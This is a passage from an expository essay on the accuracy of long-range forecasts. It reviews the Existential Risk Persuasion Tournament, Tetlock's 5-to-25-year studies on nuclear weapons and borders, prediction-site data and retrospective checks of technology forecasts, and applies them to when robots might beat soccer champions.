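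### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Delphi respondents may move toward the group's dates because they have seen only a summary and have little reason to defend their own. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed much more time and better reasons to argue. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The questions' horizons ranged from a few years to the end of the century.

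According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages designed to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a reason to share their best arguments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the event, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into estimates both groups could accept.

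Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic than the other side, especially about the long-term danger from AI.

Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners, who would treat a well-informed opponent's opinion as evidence and adjust their own. They suggest instead that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could check their forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same people also overestimated how worried others were.

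The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would expect little harm in the next few years and much more later on. The overestimate is harder to explain this way because it concerns what other participants believed rather than AI itself.

The experts were not typical of their fields either. The organisers recruited them partly through groups that work on existential risk, and people who have built a career on such a risk may be unusually hard to persuade that it is small. RoboCup members might converge more in a similar exercise. But the tournament shows that experts can argue at length, with rewards for good arguments, and still disagree almost as much as before, so more discussion alone may not settle the differences between robot timelines.

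### Whether short-range accuracy shows whom to believe

If the two sides can't persuade each other, outsiders might be able to judge which side to trust from their records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

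The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts because individual errors cancelled out, but it was no more accurate than the trend rule. These forecasts looked less than three years ahead. Forecasting up to 25 years ahead, as in the study by Tetlock and colleagues, is a harder test.

Some errors did not cancel out because both groups erred in the same direction. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On clean technology, both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Averaging the two medians gives $4.00, which misses by $3.50, the average of the two groups'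 errors.

On four questions about AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about the long-range danger from AI, because four questions are very few and faster AI progress would affect all of them together. Forecasters can also foresee rapid progress and be wrong about what it will lead to.

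The institute then looked for a link between forecasters' accuracy on all 38 questions and their beliefs about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

This result supports the premise that nobody can yet tell which long-range forecaster is right, but the test could have missed a modest correlation. Even with answers from all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from average ones. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can repeat the comparison with forecasts made eight years earlier.

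## Whether expert forecasts lose their value after five years

The 2050 match is 24 years away, while the tournament questions scored so far covered less than three years. Sceptics often claim that experts' accuracy falls to chance about five years out. If so, the dates RoboCup members gave for the first full match, with a median about 20 years away, would be no better than guesses.

### Where the claim comes from

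The claim goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities about the politics and economies of some 60 countries. Each specialist answered questions about four countries, two inside and two outside their own field. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Most questions had a shorter and a longer version, covering for example two and five years, or the next election and the one after it.

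Some questions were about events 10 or 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts had reached their target dates, and none of the 25-year ones had. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the study for Open Philanthropy, learned from Tetlock that "short-term" in the book meant one to two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five. The book's results therefore contain almost nothing about forecasts beyond five years.

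In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock said there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He added that in his earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". The first claim was reasonable when hardly anyone had scored ten-year forecasts, but a lack of evidence for long-range skill does not show that nobody has it. The second is easy to misread, because accuracy can decline toward chance and still be well above it.

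In 2024, Tetlock himself and his colleagues rejected the stronger reading, that the 2005 study showed forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile. They wrote that the study "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

The claim could be true even if the 2005 study did not establish it. For a five-year limit to apply to robot soccer, forecast accuracy would have to fall as the horizon grows, be close to chance by year five and not recover after that. Technology would also have to be about as hard to forecast as politics.

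### How far accuracy had fallen by year five

Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy give the 2005 scores. Lower is better for calibration error, and higher is better for discrimination.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in their own field | 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Specialists in their own field | Usually 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
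| Specialists outside their field | 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Specialists outside their field | Usually 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The specialists' discrimination score in their own field fell by about a fifth between the two horizons, from 0.027 to 0.021. Tetlock explained that a score of 0.01 means forecasters predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes, so the specialists predicted roughly 16% at the first horizon and 13% at the second. Their typical calibration error rose only slightly, from 15 to 16 percentage points. Muehlhauser had expected a larger fall, based on how people describe the study.

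If discrimination kept falling at this rate, it would reach zero for forecasts about 13 years ahead. That estimate is a straight line through two points, so it is weak evidence of when forecasts become worthless, but it shows that the 2005 scores do not put the limit at five years.

If the calibration and discrimination scores combine in the usual way, specialists forecasting in their own field had almost no advantage over the base rate to lose, even at one to two years. A forecaster scores worse than the base rate when their calibration error exceeds their discrimination. The specialists' Brier score would have been 0.004 better than the base rate's at one to two years and 0.005 worse at three to five, and both differences are tiny compared with the base rate's own score of about 0.17.

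Experts did lose their advantage over outsiders. At three to five years, specialists forecasting outside their field discriminated between outcomes just as well as those forecasting inside it, and were slightly better calibrated. The study gives some support to the claim that specialist knowledge of politics stops helping within five years. That is different from forecasts losing their value, because an informed outsider's forecast could still be useful at that distance.

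### Whether accuracy falls as the horizon grows

Forecasts of the same event usually become more accurate as it approaches. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project collected forecasts that mostly looked one to six months ahead, and Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished chart of their accuracy. Just before a question closed, nearly everyone was on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

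Some forecasters' accuracy fell to chance after one year, not five, while others showed no decline between four months and a year. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the forecaster and the subject, so a single limit for all experts would be surprising.

Part of the improvement near the deadline can also occur without anyone getting better at prediction. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each month. A year before the deadline, the best possible forecast is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, and its expected Brier score is 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.25. One month before the deadline, the forecaster either knows that the event has happened or gives it a 5% chance, and the expected score is about 0.03. The forecaster knows no more about any future month than before, but fewer uncertain months remain.

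For any question of the form "will robots do this by that year?", a later year gives the event more time to happen, which brings a rare event's probability closer to 50% and makes its outcome harder to predict. A fair test of long-range skill therefore has to compare the forecasters with the base rate at each horizon, using the same list of events throughout.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

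Tetlock and colleagues came close to such a test with forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The participants gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the team could not score the last forecasts until 2022.

In both years, participants forecast which of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. The 1997 group included 11 experts on nuclear weapons and nine on border conflicts, who said they had written articles or other analyses on the subject. The other participants were highly educated generalists.

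| Subject | Horizon | Events that happened | Brier score of the base rate | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

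Over all three horizons, the experts on nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons, although many of the same people answered both sets of questions in 1997.

The nuclear experts' advantage came mostly from better distinguishing the events that happened from those that did not. They gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. This counts against the suspicion that experts on a danger simply give it higher probabilities.

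These results contradict a general five-year limit. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was about half that of the base rate, even though the base rate was calculated with hindsight. On borders, both groups' error at five years was about a third lower than the base rate's, so their forecasts were still well above chance when, according to the claim, they should have fallen to chance.

Accuracy kept falling after year five. The forecasters' average Brier score rose by 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and by 0.005 a year for borders, so Tetlock and colleagues describe error as growing 2.5 times faster for borders. But the base rate's score also rose, by about 0.004 a year on both subjects, because more events happen in a longer period. The forecasters' error therefore grew more slowly than the base rate's on nuclear weapons but slightly faster on borders, where their advantage over the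 base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trends beyond their data. Shortly after year 50, both groups' border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear experts would still do better than that after a century. Always saying 50% normally scores badly for rare events, but border changes would no longer be rare over 50 years. If 23% of borders change every 25 years, about 41% would change within 50, and forecasting the base rate would score 0.24, almost the same as always saying 50%. The border forecasts would have lost nearly all their value by then. However, a curve through only three horizons is weak evidence for anything a century away.

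### What averaging added

Tetlock and colleagues drew 500 random groups of forecasters at each group size and scored each group's combined forecast. With enough members, the groups beat both the average individual and the base rate on both subjects and at every horizon. Each extra member helped less than the one before. The gain from combining forecasts was largest at 25 years.

They also tested a more elaborate method that tries to combine the different information each forecaster has. It did best at five and ten years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters may still know different useful things about the next ten years, while their disagreements over 25 years may be mostly random error, which a plain average largely cancels.

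If the same is true of robot forecasts, differences in knowledge may explain little of the gap between a roboticist who predicts 2040 and one who predicts 2070. An average of many such dates would then be a better guide than any one expert's reasoning. However, this is a guess based on a study of countries, in which the plain average had a small advantage.

Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance within 25 years. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose less than this formula gives. The nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to it.

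The yearly chance of a robot victory should rise as robots improve, so a roboticist's long-range probability should be even higher than the formula gives. Someone who gives robots a 10% chance of winning by 2031 and only 15% by 2051 would have to explain why most of that chance falls in the first five years.

### How much weight the 25-year results can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that long-range questions were never a priority in the original research. They chose events that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance of success, and they concede that the result came partly from "loading the methodological dice". Nobody should expect the same accuracy in forecasts of election winners 25 years ahead.

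The samples were also very small. In 1988 there were only four nuclear experts, and some questions got only three answers. Across both years, five nuclear forecasts at the 25-year horizon came true, but they involved only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because participants forecast them in both years.

The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the nuclear result. They compare the groups on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but these combinations are not independent. A country that tests a bomb in 1998 counts as a success at several horizons, and an expert who was right about Pakistan is credited each time.

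Tetlock and colleagues repeated the comparison without the easy cases, since sceptics could object that anyone who followed the news in 1997 knew that Pakistan was a more likely nuclear power than Sweden. The experts still did better on the three countries that tested weapons, and also when the list included Iran, or Iran together with Iraq, Syria and Libya. This answers the objection, but it leaves even fewer cases.

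Participants could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding makes little difference to the Brier score, but it hides whether a forecaster thought an event had a 4% chance or none. Participants also had only about a minute for each country, so more careful forecasts might have been better.

Luck could have changed the ranking as well. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the same 10- and 25-year forecasts would have given the experts a Brier score of 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

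Similarly, robots have never beaten the champions at soccer, so a forecaster who always gives them a low probability of winning will score well every year until they win.

### Why distant forecasts can score better

Websites where members of the public make predictions provide far more long-range forecasts. Charles Dillon analysed two of these sites for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. From PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, he collected 47,548 forecasts on about 14,000 questions, including 1,369 forecasts of events more than five years away. The last column of the table gives the score the forecasters would have received if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

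| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The most distant forecasts had the best scores. Taken at face value, this would mean people can predict the next decade better than the next year. Dillon found no large difference in forecasters' experience across horizons, so the better scores probably do not come from better forecasters.

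The likely explanation is that the long-range questions were easier. This can hide a real loss of accuracy. Suppose, for example, forecasters do worse at long range on both easy and hard questions, but half of the long-range questions are easy, compared with a fifth of the short-range ones.

| Horizon | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Share of easy questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
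| Short | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.164 |
| Long | 0.05 | 0.24 | 50% | 0.145 |

The overall score improved from 0.164 to 0.145, even though the forecasters got worse at both kinds of question. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The ideal scores in the last column of Dillon's table fit this explanation. They are lower for the distant questions, and an ideal score is low when forecasters give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so forecasters must have been more confident about those questions. Their actual scores were worse than the ideal ones by a nearly constant amount, 0.024 at under a year and 0.022 beyond five years. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from questions on which people could safely be more confident.

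The blogger niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, tested the explanation more directly by comparing forecasts of the same question made at different times. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, forecasts made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate. So accuracy does fall as the horizon lengthens, but comparing different questions can fail to show it.

On Metaculus, Dillon found the more familiar pattern of lower accuracy at longer horizons, even across questions. On 798 questions, the community's combined forecast had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.151 for horizons of under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 for the two groups of longer horizons. Dillon could not test a five-year limit with these data, because Metaculus had opened only in 2015 and had few resolved questions with such long horizons.

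Niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become no better than chance, by fitting curves to the scores. Across all forecasts, the estimates ranged from less than a day to 18 years, depending on the website and the type of curve. When niplav fitted a curve to each question separately, the average was more than 10²⁰ years, because a few questions showed almost no decline. These estimates don't support a cutoff of five years or any other figure.

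Forecasters will also seem to lose their skill much faster than they do if researchers ask mostly easy questions about next year and hard ones about the next decade. The scores for nuclear weapons and borders are more informative than those from the website's much larger collection because participants forecast the same countries at every horizon.

### Forecasting too many events

Rethink Priorities also reports a consistent error on both websites. Events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow with the horizon. To describe it, Dillon fitted a straight line to half of the PredictionBook forecasts by people who had made at least 25. For a stated probability p more than five years ahead, the line gives

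corrected probability = 0.86p − 0.11

A forecast of 60% would become about 41%. For horizons of under a year, the corresponding line changes 60% only to 55%.

Dillon suggests that people neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether some particular thing will happen, and a detailed, plausible idea can seem more likely than it is. Forecasters may also be reluctant to give a very low probability to something that has years to happen. Or they may start from 50% when they know little, although only 29% of Metaculus questions had resolved positively by late 2019. But distant questions received a smaller share of forecasts near 50%, which counts against this last explanation.

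Dillon's measure of the horizon may also have produced part of the pattern. He counted the time to the day a question was resolved, not to its deadline. A question about whether something will happen within ten years can resolve positively after two, but it can normally resolve negatively only at the end. Questions about events that happen early therefore count as short-range, which leaves too many negative answers among the long-range questions.

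Suppose people correctly give a 60% chance to each of 100 events happening within ten years, and the 60 that happen are spread evenly over that period. Thirty happen in the first five years. Of the 70 questions that take longer to resolve, only 30 (43%) resolve positively, so the 60% forecasts appear far too high. How much this affected the real data depends on how many questions had such deadlines, but the effect could be large.

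The forecasts of 1988 and 1997 had fixed horizons, so they avoid this problem. Participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons within 25 years by an average of six percentage points, while their forecasts about borders were three points too low. The direction of the error seems to depend on the subject.

Dillon meant the line as a rough description of past errors, not as a correction for new forecasts, and the longest forecasts on PredictionBook looked only about ten years ahead. It therefore should not be used to adjust the Metaculus forecast of a 59% chance that robots beat professionals by 2050, which it would lower to about 40%. The line is still a reason to be careful with high probabilities for robot milestones, especially when a forecaster can describe in detail how a victory would happen but has not considered how often similar projects succeed on time.

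### From politics to technology

Even a reliable five-year limit for political forecasts would not necessarily apply to robots. In his review for the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser notes that party control in established democracies changes regularly and is very hard to predict even one or two elections ahead, while other things follow stable trends for decades. He leaves open whether Tetlock's 2005 questions were harder or easier than the long-range questions a grantmaker faces.

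Some technologies should be easier to forecast than elections. Engineers can measure a robot's speed or a battery's capacity every year, and physical laws limit what they can build. Tetlock and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the difference between their results on nuclear weapons and on borders. The science behind building a nuclear weapon is well understood, whereas political scientists know much less about what makes a border move. If this is right, robotics experts might keep their advantage for longer than election experts do.

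But the experts were good at forecasting who would adopt an existing technology, since the nuclear questions were mainly about that rather than whether a technology would work. The first atomic bomb dates from 1945, and by 1997 several countries had built their own. One forecaster wrote that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The hard part was judging which governments wanted one badly enough, and which ones other countries could stop.

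No robot team can yet beat the World Cup winners, and engineers do not know how to build one that could. Forecasters have to judge whether several problems, including some that may not have come up yet, will be solved by a certain date. Accurate forecasts about Pakistan and North Korea are weak evidence of that ability. Old forecasts of new technologies are a closer comparison, although they rarely included probabilities.

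## Technology forecasts checked after ten to thirty years

Researchers can study forecasts with horizons of 20 or 30 years without waiting until 2050, because people have been publishing them for decades. Several teams have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. They report success rates from 14% to 89%, but much of that range comes from different definitions of success.

### Forecasts collected for the Pentagon

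In 2011, the Tauri Group, an American company later called Bryce Space and Technology, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and time horizon, affected its accuracy.

Their rule allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction. A five-year forecast could miss by a year and a half, and a 20-year forecast by six years. A forecast made in 2026 that robots will first beat the champions in 2050 would succeed if they did so between about 2043 and 2057. It would fail if they won in 2035, even though the forecaster would have been right that robots could win by 2050.

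Under this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded both at one to five years and at six to ten years, but only 14% did at 11 years or more, according to a summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Accuracy therefore fell after ten years, not after five as the popular claim about expert forecasts would suggest, even though the rule gave forecasters more room for error beyond ten years.

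Of the nine attributes, only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than those based on judgement. But asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that asking experts is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If that is right, a roboticist's list of future robot skills is more trustworthy than the dates attached to it.

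Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies also did better than the rest. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) suggests that such technologies produce more measurements to extrapolate from, which is plausible but untested. Technology area, one of the nine attributes, had no statistically significant effect overall, so the advantage of robotics may have been luck.

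Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, wrote a much larger follow-up for the Pentagon in 2012. According to New Space Economy, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Short-range forecasts were again the most accurate, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, so the results offer no reliable way to tell which forecasts will come true.

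### Horizons of ten years and more

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long horizons only, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. The team checked 435 forecasts, again allowing an error of 30% of the horizon.

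| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | about 17% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | about 31% |

The success rate did not fall with the horizon, but the last column suggests that skill may have. Mullins modelled a guess by assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A forecast with a horizon of T years has a window of 1 + 0.6T years in which it can succeed, so a guess succeeds with probability

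(1 + 0.6T) / 59

This is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year one. The figures for the two longer groups assume that horizons were spread evenly within each. At ten years, forecasters did almost three times as well as a guess, but beyond 20 years they did only slightly better.

The comparison is rough, because the choice of 59 years is arbitrary and in the model every event happens. Only 236 of the 423 events that Mullins used in the statistical tests had happened. A guess about events that may never happen would do worse, so the forecasters would look better by comparison. Open Philanthropy does not find this kind of benchmark convincing. But the window widens with the horizon whatever benchmark is used, so a constant success rate is not evidence of constant skill.

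It is also unclear why this study found no drop after ten years when Fye and colleagues found a large one. The wider range of subjects does not explain this, because the technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37%. The company and the rule were the same, but the documents were different, and success rates vary enough between documents that the choice can decide the result. In the 2018 study, 19 of 28 forecasts from a NASA report called *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study at RAND.

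The same problem affects the comparison of methods. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts tested | Event happened | Happened within the allowed window | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
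| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10 years |

Experts came last in every column. Only a third of the events they forecast had happened, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen. But all except one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the last row mainly reflects that study. All the qualitative trend forecasts also came from one document. The table can't separate the effect of a method from the effects of the people who used it and the subjects they chose.

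For experts, the data don't support Mullins's claim that all the methods are more accurate than an uninformed guess. The experts' success rate was 17%, compared with 21% for a guess averaged over all horizons. The difference was small enough to be luck, but the statistical test checked only whether a method was worse than guessing, so it could not show that experts were better. An appendix counts nine expert successes instead of ten and gives a p-value of 0.04, which would make the experts significantly worse than a guess. But nine successes out of 61, tested against 21%, should give a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant.

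The experts did particularly poorly at the longest horizons. About a quarter of their forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and all of these failed, even though the rule allowed an error of more than ten years in either direction.

Some of the failures reflect problems with the checking more than poor forecasting. The RAND panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. The experts presumably had something new in mind but did not describe it. The checkers counted a 1975 robotics forecast for 1995 as a failure because they decided that the event had already happened in 1961. Forecasters don't predict events they know have already happened, so either the forecaster or the checkers had probably misunderstood something. Mullins excluded this forecast and 11 other extreme cases from the statistical tests.

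The study also reports that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. This covers only events that have happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. The experts' events that happened came six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. But two-thirds of their events had not happened, and many of those forecasts were presumably too optimistic. If robots have not beaten the champions by 2060, this kind of average will still leave out a forecast of 2050, while a forecast of 2070 that turns out ten years too late will be counted as soon as robots win.

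### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known old list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list of forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 that the judge could not see what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

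About 45% of the forecasts passed. The highest-scoring forecasts were of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. The lowest-scoring were of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

An average score can hide disagreement about the facts. If four judges gave a forecast 1 and four gave it 3, it would pass with an average of 2, although half the panel thought the event had not happened. The judges disagreed especially about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, and agreed most about items that were easy to interpret, such as the satellite broadcasts.

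Albright divided the list into nine fields, with no separate field for robotics. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation, quoted by Kott and Perconti, is that computing power and its cost were already following steady trends in 1967. Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends, but they had no similar trends for hibernation.

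Unlike most authors of such lists, Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that for each innovation, someone responsible could be found who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. If they gave every item a probability of 92.5% and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score would be

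0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² ≈ 0.47

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%. If every item is read as 65%, the score would be 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

He prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 less likely possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Items on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%. Kahn and Wiener said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of very likely innovations seems intended as a prediction.

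### Military technologies for 2020

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable conclusion about forecasts of military technology. They searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and chose five sets of forecasts: a magazine article, a think tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the results of an Army project and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare that were specific enough to judge.

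Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, each covering only the subjects they felt qualified to assess. They scored statements on a scale from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true), with 0.5 meaning half true. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing opinion and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if anyone, in any country, had tested and demonstrated a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into service experimentally, even if it was not in wide use. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity, and they did not want to mark down a technology forecast for errors about politics.

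The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Within these groups, sensing scored 0.95, and vehicles and other platforms scored 0.66. Weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

Several statements were about robots. One was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Seven of nine judges called this entirely true, and the other two gave it 0.7 and 0.3. Another was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, which six of eight judges called entirely true and one entirely false. Neither statement requires the machine to make its own decisions, so a remote-controlled vehicle might have satisfied both, but RoboCup's goal would not allow remote control.

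The paper appeared in 2018, two years before most of the target dates, and some of the Army project's forecasts were for 2025. This makes the result more impressive where technologies had already arrived, but any forecast that something would *not* be available could still turn out to be wrong. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) gives the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on how accuracy is defined.

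The phrase "or better" covers two looser measures from the original paper. The rate is 81% if every statement judged at least half true counts as correct, and 89% if a statement counts as correct for pointing to a promising direction in which research was advancing and still active. By the second measure, a forecast that robots would beat the world champions at soccer by 2020 could be called correct today, since robot soccer research is active and progressing.

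Kott and Perconti had reasons to hope for a good result. When they wrote the paper, Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they argue that long-range forecasts can help people like themselves manage research. However, they published all 81 statements, so readers can check what the forecasters claimed, and they acknowledge that the study does not count important technologies that nobody predicted.

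### Why the success rates differ

| Study | Horizon | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event happens within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
| Mullins | Over 20 years | The same | 36% |
| Albright | 33 years | Average score of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | System ready by the date, with partial credit | 76% |

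These rates measure different things. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a guided mortar round would exist in 2020, and an army had one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as entirely true because the round existed by 2020. Mullins would count it as a failure because 2005 is outside the allowed window, which runs from about 2013 to 2027. The first score reflects that the forecaster was right about the technology, and the second reflects that the date was wrong by 15 years.

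Counting partly realised forecasts as successes also raises some of the rates. Later checks of the Japanese Delphi surveys found that 28% of the topics from the first survey had been realised and another 36% partly realised. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The combined totals are almost the same, at 64% and 68%, but the first survey's rate for fully realised topics is nearly three times the fifth's. Both checks counted whatever had been realised by the time of the check, so they are weak evidence of whether the experts had the dates right.

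Vague wording can let judges count the same forecast as a success or a failure. Open Philanthropy cites a prediction from 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet may have achieved it in time, but if it means billions, the prediction was decades too early. The same exercise included a prediction of "many menial robot services" by 2000. It didn't specify how many services or how widely people would use them, so a judge who thought of factory robots might accept it, while one who thought of household servants might not.

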